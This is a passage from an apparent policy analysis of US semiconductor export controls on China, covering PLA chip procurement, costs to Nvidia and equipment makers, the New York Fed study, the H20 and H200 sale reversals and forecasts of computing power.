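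The PLA can also benefit from American chips without owning any, by using AI models that Chinese companies trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick found military requests for DeepSeek's models in systems for translation, analysing flight paths, controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, cyberattack training and propaganda. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 H100s, and DeepSeek and Alibaba models to run on them, for research on radar-type and infrared signatures. These requests show that the PLA is interested in such systems, but not that the systems work or that soldiers use them.

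Chinese military researchers have reportedly also used American AI models to train defence systems (Baptista, 2026), which chip controls do not address.

It is harder to tell how far the PLA has moved to Huawei's chips. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* mentions regulations that encourage the military to buy Chinese technology, and many of the notices in CSET's collection require it. But some "domestic" servers contain Nvidia chips, so these requirements don't prove that the PLA has switched.

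### Police and surveillance systems

Much less is public about the chips used in Chinese surveillance. In October 2019, three years before the main chip controls, BIS put Hikvision, SenseTime, iFlytek and other companies on the Entity List over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The PLA has since requested iFlytek's models, so the same supplier can serve both the surveillance and military markets.

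The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that China's leaders consider AI and big data crucial for social control. In a December letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) named companies that it said contributed to the PLA and to internal security. These documents are evidence about intentions and suppliers, but they do not establish that the police lack chips or that the controls have made surveillance worse or more expensive.

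One reason to expect the controls to have only a small effect on surveillance is that they mainly restrict powerful chips. Once developers have trained a model to recognise faces, fairly weak chips can run it, and a camera network needs many such chips rather than one powerful cluster. The controls would matter more if the police began using large AI models to search large amounts of video and private messages. To measure the effect, INR could compare the chips specified in police tenders over several years, the price per camera and the functions that buyers drop.

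### Why military effects are so hard to measure

The PLA's known purchases are tiny compared with the civilian market. If each of the roughly 500 attempts in WireScreen's records was for 16 chips, as in the laboratory's request for H100s, the total would be 8,000 chips over seven years. By CNAS's median estimate, smugglers brought that many into China every three weeks in 2024. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) cites a Reuters review that found more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips. The 56 chips in the C4ADS study cost less than a thousandth of that. Secret purchases could be much larger, but even ten times as many chips would be hard to detect in national totals.

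The PLA also chooses which procurement notices to publish. If it began withholding notices for its most sensitive purchases, the number of Nvidia chips in public records would fall even if it were buying more of them. The remaining notices would mostly be for routine work at universities, making the PLA look less advanced than it is.

Civilian suppliers also make military chip use harder to trace. CSET counted 1,560 winning organisations in 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. State companies and defence research institutes took eleven of the top fifteen places, so the traditional arms industry still leads. But an assessor who tracked only those organisations would miss hundreds of smaller suppliers, whose chip purchases look entirely civilian.

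Many weapons use older chips that BIS does not restrict, and the same may be true of much of the PLA's AI. CSET expected the PLA to adopt AI that runs on board a vehicle or weapon, where there is no room for a data-centre processor, though the software may still have been trained on one. The Department of Defense's 2025 report described the AI in China's advertised unmanned systems as either aspirational or modest. Most of these systems still needed people to set targets in advance or steer them remotely. The controls could be the reason, but it could equally be the PLA's unfinished doctrine or the difficulty of making any autonomous weapon reliable.

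### Whether to restrict everyone in order to reach the military

The purchasing records support BIS's view that exporters can't separate military from civilian buyers. Northwestern Polytechnical has been on the Entity List for 25 years and still gets American chips from Chinese resellers. A targeted crackdown on these resellers would be difficult because there are so many of them and because chips in transit "do not carry an easily observable signature" (CSET, quoted in Defense One, 2022).

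McFaul and Bresnick add that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. If the PLA adopts those models, slowing the laboratories also slows the PLA. A list of military buyers could not achieve this, because releasing a model that anyone can download would not by itself put DeepSeek on the list.

However, Beijing can give the armed forces priority. Suppose the controls cut China's supply from 1,000,000 chips to 250,000, and the PLA wants 10,000. It can still have all 10,000, while civilian users lose 750,000. Broad controls would then greatly harm Chinese business and American sales for almost no military benefit. CSET's own study, written before the October 2022 rule, warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would alienate partners in the region and endanger the American chip industry. It recommended controls based on the features of high-end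 chips. BIS adopted roughly that approach, but applied the controls to every buyer in China.

Jensen Huang argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and doesn't need them to build up its forces. The first claim is hard to accept fully because PLA units kept requesting Nvidia chips by name in procurement notices. The second could still be true, since a buyer may prefer Nvidia chips but manage with Huawei's.

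Both sides could be right about different uses. The controls are unlikely to keep a few hundred chips from a missile designer. Broad controls can delay the PLA's use of frontier models, but only by as much as they delay Chinese developers, probably months. That delay matters for cyberattacks, where a better model is useful almost at once, but hardly matters for a missile that takes ten years to develop. The case for broad controls would be much stronger if the PLA needed to run AI on a huge scale during a war. It would then have to take over civilian data centres, and China's total computing power would limit what it could do.

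### What intelligence agencies have published and could add

The most direct judgements American officials have published on Chinese chips and AI concern the country's AI sector, not its armed forces. The Department of Defense wrote that in 2024 the sector "remained constrained by its limited access to high-performance AI accelerators". It said China was trying to cope through more efficient software, stockpiling, shell companies, domestic manufacturing, and acquiring foreign engineers and designs. The same report says Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones that year, and that the PLA can draw on the Chinese models.

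In November 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The report called China's gap in computing power "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips", according to Stan (2026) in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*. It also found that the PLA was trying to evade the controls. The commission is not an intelligence agency, and a national gap in computing power does not show how much computing power the PLA lacks.

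The U.S. Intelligence Community's annual threat assessment (2026), published in March, calls China the most capable competitor in AI. It says China aims to overtake the United States as the global leader by 2030 and is speeding up efforts to depend less on the United States for chips. The sections on AI and China do not assess whether the controls are working, which is unsurprising in a document about threats over the coming year. The agencies also offer policymakers more information in classified settings.

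Intelligence agencies could fill gaps in the procurement notices. Intercepted messages, informants and shipping data might show where Northwestern Polytechnical's suppliers got their chips, and whether they sold more to buyers who don't publish notices. Internal Chinese complaints about late deliveries or cancelled projects would be better evidence of a shortage than procurement requests, however many there were. The agencies would have to look just as hard for projects that got everything they requested, or they would overestimate how common shortages are.

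Analysts could also study a few specific programmes, such as a hypersonic missile, a drone swarm and a cyber unit, and try to find out which chips the engineers use, how long they wait for computing time and what they would do with more. If a missile's designers spend six months of a six-year programme waiting for simulations, chips that are twice as fast would save them about three months. Such an estimate would have a wide margin of error, but it would address BIS's purpose in imposing the controls.

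## Costs to American companies: accounts and statistical studies

Companies publish accounts, so the costs of the controls to American business are easier to study than the effects on the Chinese military. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers, for example, fell by a fifth in the year to January 2026, while its total revenue rose by two thirds. It is harder to work out what companies would have earned without the controls, and who made the sales they lost.

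### Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers

The table uses revenue from Nvidia's accounts and research spending from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. Nvidia's financial years end in late January, so its financial year 2026 is mostly calendar 2025.

| Financial year | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion |
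| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% | $12.9 billion |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% | $18.5 billion |
| 2027, first half | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% | $13.4 billion |

Nvidia's Chinese revenue doubled in the year after BIS tightened the chip limits in October 2023, because Nvidia could sell the H20, which fitted the new limits, and demand for AI was growing everywhere. The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 did far more damage, with revenue from Chinese customers falling from $9.7 billion in the quarter that ended that month to $4.0 billion in the next.

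Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and for orders it had already placed with suppliers. Without the charge, its operating profit that quarter would have been about a fifth higher. As well as taking the charge, Nvidia lost sales. It sold $4.6 billion of H20-generation data-centre chips to China in that quarter and none in the same quarter of 2026. At that rate, a year of lost sales comes to about $18 billion, or 8.5% of Nvidia's revenue in financial year 2026.

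A larger estimate of the lost revenue, $27 billion, assumes that Chinese customers would still have provided 19% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. This is probably too high, because it also assumes that Chinese demand would have grown as fast as American demand and that Nvidia could have made all the extra chips. In August 2026 Nvidia reported "certain supply constraints". If other customers bought the chips that China would have taken, the true loss in fiscal 2026 could be close to zero, apart from losses on stock made specially for China.

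Competition in China and Beijing's own restrictions also contributed to the lost sales. In November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large orders had not arrived because of geopolitics and an "increasingly competitive market in China", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). In 2026 the US licensed some of Nvidia's H200 sales, but the Chinese government then restricted them. Attributing the whole decline to US rules would count losses caused by Beijing's decisions as costs of the US controls.

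Nvidia now counts revenue as coming from China when the direct customer has its headquarters there, wherever the products are shipped. It used the shipping destination until late 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), so figures in older reports are not comparable. The new method explains how revenue from Chinese customers doubled to $7.9 billion from May to July 2026 although H200-generation shipments to China were worth less than $0.9 billion. The rest presumably includes video game chips, networking equipment, and servers that Chinese manufacturers build for customers elsewhere.

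Nvidia is growing quickly without Chinese data centres. It forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, as much as in the whole of financial 2025, and assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The controls may still have cost Nvidia sales in China, but these figures make it hard to argue that they have put the company in financial difficulty.

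### Sales of chipmaking equipment

Equipment makers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA depend on China much more than Nvidia does. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the five largest equipment suppliers' combined sales in China grew rapidly during the first two years of the controls.

That boom is a poor baseline for measuring what the controls cost, because Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling machines and their purchases would have fallen afterwards under any policy. China's share of Applied Materials' revenue peaked during the stockpiling, at 45% in the first quarter of the company's 2024 financial year, and had fallen to 29% by late 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. On a year's revenue of $28 billion, that drop of 16 percentage points is about $4.5 billion.

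Applied Materials' own estimate of the cost of a single rule change was much smaller. In November 2025 it expected wider restrictions to cost it $600 million in its 2026 financial year, according to the financial news site Parameter. The restrictions had also blocked $110 million in shipments the previous quarter, until Washington temporarily reversed them after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Because of the reversal, the $110 million may have been more delayed than lost, and the $600 million may have shrunk too. Companies have reason to exaggerate such losses to lawmakers, but Applied Materials gave these figures to investors, to whom it had less reason to exaggerate.

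Applied Materials (2025) reported that its revenue grew by only 4% in financial 2025, to $28.4 billion, and fell slightly in the last quarter. Weaker Chinese sales noticeably reduced the total that year. AI orders then rose sharply, and revenue grew by 21% in financial 2026 to a record $34.45 billion (Kwon, 2026, *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑*). The increase was ten times the $600 million that the company had expected to lose. Revenue in the last quarter was 53% higher than a year earlier, which Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) attributes to demand from AI.

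According to the House committee's figures, Lam's sales to restricted Chinese companies fell in 2024, but its sales to Chinese companies not yet on a restriction list rose by more. An assessor would therefore need Lam's sales broken down by customer to see the loss, because it doesn't appear in the total for China.

### The New York Fed study

Company accounts can't show what would have happened without the controls. The best attempt to estimate this is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. The researchers work at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts, not for the chip industry.

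One study examined what happens to American suppliers when BIS puts one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. It took 732 Chinese names from the Entity List and two other BIS lists, then used a commercial database of business relationships to find the American companies that sold to them. The share price analysis covers 250 listings that affected 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. The revenue and employment analysis covers 655 companies that export to China, 126 of which were affected.

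They compared each affected supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to a listed customer. The estimate is, in essence:

**effect = change at affected suppliers − change at similar exporters**

If revenue grew by 5% at affected suppliers and by 14% at the others, the estimated effect would be about −9%, even though revenue grew in both groups. The comparison covers three years before and after each listing.

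| Outcome | Estimated effect on affected suppliers |
|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 trading days | 2.5% lower |
| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
| Operating profit | Lower by 25% of its average |
| Employees | 6.6% fewer |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | No significant change |
| Number of American customers | No significant change |

Banks also lent these suppliers less and charged them more. The suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States, Europe or allied Asian countries within three years. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese companies that were on no list, and started 60% to 68% fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared either that these companies would be listed later or that they might resell to a listed company. If so, the controls cost suppliers more than the sales they forbid, and also keep some American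 technology from companies that BIS had not chosen to restrict.

The researchers multiplied the average loss, $857 million, by 156 suppliers to get the study's often-quoted total of $130 billion in lost market value. This total is the fall in what investors thought the companies were worth, based on all their expected future profits. It is not an annual loss, and adding it to lost revenue would count the same damage twice.

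The estimated 8.6% fall in revenue seems high. Chinese companies made up only 9.4% of the affected suppliers' customers on average, so losing a few of them should not cut revenue that much unless they were unusually big buyers, as Huawei certainly was. But the researchers also left out 17 of the 156 cases, in which the supplier's share price had reacted more strongly to a later listing of the same customer. They reasoned that the first listing might have covered only a minor subsidiary. This is sensible, but choosing cases by how investors reacted could push the estimate up. They report similar but less precise results with all the cases included.

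The study provides little evidence about the chip rules of October 2022 and later. Those rules apply to sales to all of China, so they hit both the affected suppliers and the comparison group, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the effect. The financial data also end in 2022, before the AI boom. Many of the suppliers make other electronics or industrial machinery, so their trouble finding new customers does not show that Nvidia would have the same trouble in 2026. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* says that affected American firms are not finding new buyers, but it relies on the same study and on information from industry experts, so it is not independent confirmation.

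The study also cannot show whether the controls were worth their cost, because it does not measure Chinese weapons, computing power or AI. Crosignani and colleagues treat the end of sales to listed companies as proof that the controls worked as intended, which is true only if the aim was compliance. They cite theoretical work in which controls can be good policy even though they harm domestic firms, including a model by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which broad semiconductor restrictions could raise welfare in the country that imposes them.

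### Innovation at Chinese companies

CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a study of controls on technology with both civilian and military uses between 2007 and 2019. The study found that the controls led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations". Crosignani and colleagues cite similar evidence from Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) that US controls encouraged Chinese innovation that relied less on American technology.

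If that is right, American companies lose sales now and face stronger competitors later. But the period studied ends three years before the main chip controls. A company that can't buy an American component may well invent a substitute if it can still buy the best machines to make it, but the 2022 rules restricted those machines too. Innovation also doesn't guarantee competitive chips. SMIC's engineers have found ingenious ways to work without EUV lithography, but their chips are still behind TSMC's.

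Researchers will struggle to repeat such studies for the newer rules because countrywide controls leave no unaffected Chinese chipmakers for comparison. They could compare companies that BIS listed early with similar companies that it listed later.

### Does lost revenue mean less research?

CSIS argues that the controls reduce the revenue that pays for the industry's very high research spending, and that less research shrinks the American lead. In an earlier analysis, CSIS warned that a loss of market share could in time undermine American firms' competitiveness.

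For Nvidia, the second step has not happened. Its research spending more than doubled between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, and rose by another 62% in the first half of fiscal 2027 compared with a year earlier. Part of that is the rising price of research, since Nvidia's spending on computing for research grew by 120%. But its spending on researchers' pay also grew by 30%, which is a large increase for one year.

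One can also estimate how much research Nvidia might have added with more Chinese sales:

**lost research = lost revenue × share of revenue spent on research**

Nvidia spent 8.6% of its revenue on research in fiscal 2026. At that rate, the high estimate of $27 billion in lost sales would have funded $2.3 billion of research, an eighth of what Nvidia actually spent. The loss to research was probably smaller, because the company was not short of money. In the first half of fiscal 2027 it spent $13.4 billion on research and returned $46 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, so it could have spent another $2 billion on research if managers had wanted to. Research spending also fell from 14% of revenue to 7.5% over these years, so it did not move in proportion to sales.

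The argument is stronger for equipment makers, which depend more on China and have smaller profits. Even so, if Applied Materials spends an eighth of its revenue on research, the $600 million in revenue it expected to lose would have paid for only $75 million of research. The company returned $4.75 billion to shareholders that year and opened a joint research centre in Silicon Valley.

The controls have probably done the most damage to smaller suppliers. Nvidia's record profits do not help a company that sells one specialised component, mostly to Chinese customers. The New York Fed study found job cuts at affected suppliers but did not measure their research spending. INR could measure that spending from published accounts, comparing companies that earned a lot in China before 2022 with similar ones that earned little.

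American companies can absorb the loss of Chinese sales at the moment because other customers are buying so much. If overall demand for AI fell, the missing Chinese revenue would matter more, perhaps just when companies were deciding which research to cancel.

### The industry's case about market share

Even if chip companies accept all these figures, they can object that the figures cover too short a period. They worry that Chinese customers that switch to Huawei will rewrite their software, train their engineers on Huawei's systems and not come back. Huawei can then use the revenue to improve its chips and sell them abroad. CSIS expects Chinese firms to offer products that are "nearly as good", which would be enough to win market share and pay for the next generation of products.

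Nvidia tells investors that openly available AI models could reduce demand for its products if people mainly run them on competitors' hardware. The risk is realistic because the best such models are Chinese and DeepSeek has published software for running its models on Huawei's chips. So far, it has not shown up in Nvidia's sales. In the six months to July 2026, revenue from customers outside China was more than double that of the same period a year earlier. However, a shift in market share could take several years to appear, and strong demand can hide it.

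The industry's case also needs a realistic forecast of what American companies would have sold in an open Chinese market. The controls cost these companies less if China would have quickly replaced American chips on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China buys $40 billion worth of AI chips a year and American companies start with 80% of the market. If the controls cut them off completely for ten years, they appear to lose $320 billion in sales. But if Beijing's push for self-reliance would have steadily reduced their share to 40% over that decade anyway, the controls cost them $240 billion.

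China would probably have replaced some of them. CSIS describes long-standing efforts to get Chinese customers to exclude American chips from their designs. In May 2023, Chinese regulators barred operators of important infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. That August, Intel gave up a $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower after China failed to approve it. These two actions count as costs of the controls only if they were retaliation, rather than part of a policy Beijing would have followed anyway. Even if they were retaliation, the failed Tower purchase wouldn't appear in a table of sales to China.

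### Who made the sales that American companies lost

H.R. 8287 would require INR to find out whether lost sales went to companies in allied countries or in China. The New York Fed study found both. Listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, keeping about the same number of suppliers overall. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue, especially those in allied countries, but the evidence that those suppliers' profits rose was inconclusive. The study combines many industries, so it has no separate results for chips and equipment.

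The AI chip sales that American companies lost in China either went to Chinese companies or were not made at all, because no company in an allied country sells a rival to Nvidia's processors on a large scale. Allied companies did gain as suppliers to Huawei, notably Samsung, which supplied memory, and TSMC, which unknowingly made dies. But Huawei expected only about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, roughly half of what Nvidia earned from all its Chinese customers in fiscal 2025. Much of the demand for Nvidia's chips must therefore have gone unmet or moved abroad. The demand that moved abroad is not a loss to Nvidia, because it still sells chips to the foreign cloud companies that rent them to Chinese developers. INR should subtract those sales from its estimate of the loss.

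Allied equipment makers were the first to take some of the American companies' sales, helped by looser rules at home. The three American suppliers' sales to listed Chinese companies fell by about $1 billion between 2022 and 2024, according to the House committee's figures. Tokyo Electron is the company most likely to have gained, because ASML has no American rival in lithography. It sold $1.23 billion worth of equipment to listed companies in 2024. That is the most it could have taken from American rivals that year, and it would have made some of those sales anyway.

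Chinese toolmakers may have gained more since then. Their share of the Chinese market reportedly rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. If those shares are by value, and foreign companies' 75% in 2024 was worth at least the $38 billion that the five largest suppliers earned, the whole market was worth at least $50 billion that year. The ten-point gain would then be worth about $5 billion a year, though Dutch and Japanese companies shared the loss with American ones.

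## What happened when chip sales to China were allowed again

Any estimate of what the controls cost Nvidia depends on how much Chinese companies would buy if both governments let them. The US government has twice allowed some chip sales to China again, for Nvidia's H20 in August 2025 and for the much faster H200 in January 2026. Nvidia sold almost nothing the first time and fairly little the second, largely because Chinese officials discouraged or blocked purchases. The reversals also partly test the common argument that the controls speed up China's move to its own chips and that selling to China slows it.

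### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia was selling China $4.6 billion worth of H20-generation chips a quarter when BIS began requiring licences for them in April 2025. BIS approved sales again in August, on the condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. Chinese regulators then raised security concerns about the H20. In September, China's antitrust authority announced that Nvidia had broken conditions the authority had set in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. That was about 1% of the earlier level, and the US government's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

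In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. On BIS's measure, total processing performance, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. The government collects the money through an import tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them to the United States for a required laboratory test. The government charges the 25% tariff when they arrive, and the chips then go on to China. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips bound for China.

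A court might strike down this arrangement. The tariff relies on a law that lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security, but these chips are imported only to be exported again. The export control law bars the government from charging fees in connection with a licence, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban on licence fees. The payment also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales, whatever officials think about security.

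### From approvals to deliveries

By May 2026, American officials had reportedly approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that officials had licensed more buyers by July, but deliveries were still negligible.

The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. Each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, but the company had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) adds that most had to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them. Nvidia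 forecast no data-centre revenue from China for the following quarter, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

The table compares the available counts. The first, the House committee's tally of American approvals, covers AI chips in general. The others come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based mostly on unnamed sources.

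| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Approved by the United States over six months | Nearly 900,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Total that Chinese officials might approve | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Received by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |

Nvidia's revenue provides a rough check on the reported Chinese limit. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It had sold less than $0.9 billion in the previous quarter. If an H200 costs $30,000, Nvidia sold at most 110,000 chips over the two quarters, which is compatible with the limit.

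The same revenue is too low to include all 600,000 chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had already counted them as licensed sales to China, it would have received at most $5,500 per chip, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile in that revenue, or the two people who gave Reuters the stockpile figure were badly wrong. INR could determine which is true from Nvidia's shipping records.

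If the number is right, Beijing gave up a lot of computing power. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile equals roughly two thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026.

Nvidia's shipments soon stopped. In mid-November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

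### What Chinese companies wanted to buy

Chinese companies wanted far more American chips than their government let in. In July 2026, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but that they should put Chinese processors first for inference. Rationing the chips this way was sensible because Chinese processors have been least satisfactory for training, while inference can give Huawei a large market for merely adequate chips.

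Prices suggest that the limits hurt Chinese buyers. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. That is about $105,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. But this was only one offer, and Northwestern Polytechnical University paid about $61,000 per H200 the same month. Small numbers of chips were also entering through intermediaries, who have an opportunity to profit from the full warehouse in Hong Kong and high prices on the mainland.

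Chinese companies also placed large orders for the RTX PRO 5500, a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with the export rules. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that those three companies had ordered more than three million cards and that all Chinese orders totaled more than six million. Six million cards would cost $68 billion at $11,400 each. Nvidia had indicated that it could make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027.

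These orders are a poor measure of real demand. One source said Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5–10% of what they requested, and a later Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, put the share at about 1%. A buyer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to order ten times what it needs. If every buyer did this, orders for six million cards would reflect real demand for 600,000.

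The RTX PRO 5500 also makes Beijing's policy harder to interpret. Chinese companies plan to use it mainly for inference, which officials reportedly wanted to run on Chinese chips, according to Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*. Officials may still block the chip before Nvidia starts commercial shipments, planned for early 2027 at the soonest, or they may have accepted that Huawei cannot supply enough chips.

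An earlier card with similar performance, the RTX 6000D, sold badly in China in 2025. The Congressional Research Service says Chinese authorities effectively blacklisted it, while Kwon says buyers found it too expensive for its performance. Nvidia has since discontinued the card, and its price in China has reportedly doubled. Both explanations for the weak sales could be true, but price would matter less in 2026, when computing power was scarcer.

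### Whether sales slow Chinese self-reliance

Opponents argue that the controls drive Chinese companies to Huawei, giving it the revenue and software it needs to improve. They expect that if Nvidia can sell freely, most Chinese developers will stay with its chips and Huawei will improve more slowly. Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

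But in 2014, before the controls, the Chinese government had already set the goal of leading the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. The Congressional Research Service adds that sales by American firms before 2018 helped China develop some competitive capabilities. Open trade therefore did not keep China dependent.

State investment rose after 2022, but it was already rising. The Big Fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan, roughly $6 billion less than it did. That difference is a crude estimate of how much the newer controls added to the fund. It may be too low, because the second round came a few months after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List and could have been partly a response. It also leaves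 out investment by local governments and private companies.

China's purchases of chipmaking machines are weaker evidence for the argument than they seem, because much of the rise after 2022 was stockpiling by companies that feared losing access to the machines. Selling Nvidia chips to China would not have removed that fear. A government could allow sales of finished chips to China while still restricting machines, so an assessor has to determine which control caused each response.

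Chinese officials apparently agree with Huang that American chips would take business from Huawei, since they would have little reason to restrict H200 imports that did not threaten domestic chipmakers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. But Beijing can prevent that loss of business by admitting some H200s for training, where it needs them most, and keeping the rest of the market for Huawei. The United States then gives China more computing power without making it much more dependent on American chips.

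Supporters of sales can reply that the offer came too late. When China's antitrust authority approved an Nvidia acquisition in 2020, it required the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs. Beijing was trying to secure American chips then, but five years later it was turning them away. The controls probably contributed to this change, and the US government did little to restore trust when it blocked the H20 in April 2025 and approved it in August. Huawei's chips also improved over those years, which would have made Beijing bolder in any case. If the controls did destroy China's trust in American suppliers, that is a better argument against having imposed them than for lifting them now, because permission to sell does not restore that trust.

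Huawei would have made about as many chips in 2026 even if China had imported more, because its output was limited by a shortage of memory rather than by demand. If Alibaba had placed an order with Nvidia instead of Huawei, Huawei could have sold those chips to another customer.

The loss could come later, if lower prices or less software support left Huawei with less money to expand. Suppose China had imported all 600,000 H200s in 2026. Suppose also that, without those imports, Huawei's output would double in each of the next two years from 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, for a total of about 5.3 million in 2027 and 2028. The imports would have to reduce that total by more than 11% to leave China with less computing power overall. A reduction that large is possible if Chinese developers abandoned Huawei's software, but not if shortages of memory and chipmaking machines continued to limit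 Huawei's production. Even then, China would have been able to use the H200s in the meantime.

### Forecasting the effect on computing power

A forecast of what sales would do to the American lead needs figures for how many chips China would buy, how powerful they are and whether they would otherwise go to someone else. A simple version divides the new Nvidia chips available outside China by China's new supply:

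**ratio = (Nvidia's output − sales to China) ÷ (Huawei's output + sales to China)**

The table uses Epoch AI's 2026 estimates of 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. The last two rows test Huang's estimate, reported by VectorShift, that China could be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia if the company could sell competitive data-centre chips there. They use assumed prices of $30,000 for an H200 and $50,000 for a B300. The B300 is a newer, Blackwell-generation chip that BIS does not let Nvidia sell to China.

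| Sales to China in a year | H100-equivalents sold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26 |
| 110,000 H200s, the most that Nvidia's revenue implies | 110,000 | 23 |
| 600,000 H200s, the stockpile in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 15 |
| 900,000 H200s, roughly the number approved | 900,000 | 12 |
| $50 billion worth of H200s | 1.7 million | 8 |
| $50 billion worth of B300s | 2.5 million | 6 |

These ratios cover one year's new chips, so they can't be compared with the estimate that the United States has about seven times China's total computing power. They also count all of Nvidia's customers outside China, not just Americans, and leave out smuggled chips, rented chips and other chipmakers. The formula assumes that Nvidia cannot increase its output, so every chip that goes to China is one that another customer loses. That assumption makes little difference, because the ratio would be 16 instead of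 15 if the 600,000 H200s were all extra production.

The number of chips that China accepts matters much more. A forecaster who estimated sales from American approvals would have expected the ratio to fall from 26 to 12, but actual sales reduced it only to about 23. Huang's $50 billion figure was also far too high as a forecast of Nvidia's 2026 sales in China, though he was describing a market open to competitive chips, not one that Beijing was restricting. Forecasts for Blackwell chips remain untested because BIS has not allowed their sale.

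Rhodium Group's forecasts for 2030 can't isolate the effect of H200 sales, because the looser and stricter policies it compares also differ on enforcement and cloud rentals. When Rhodium published the forecasts in December 2026, the situation had already moved towards the stricter policy, because Nvidia had stopped its shipments and BIS had restricted overseas rentals. It will take years to see whether Chinese production grows quickly as a result.

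### Why the reversals are a weak experiment

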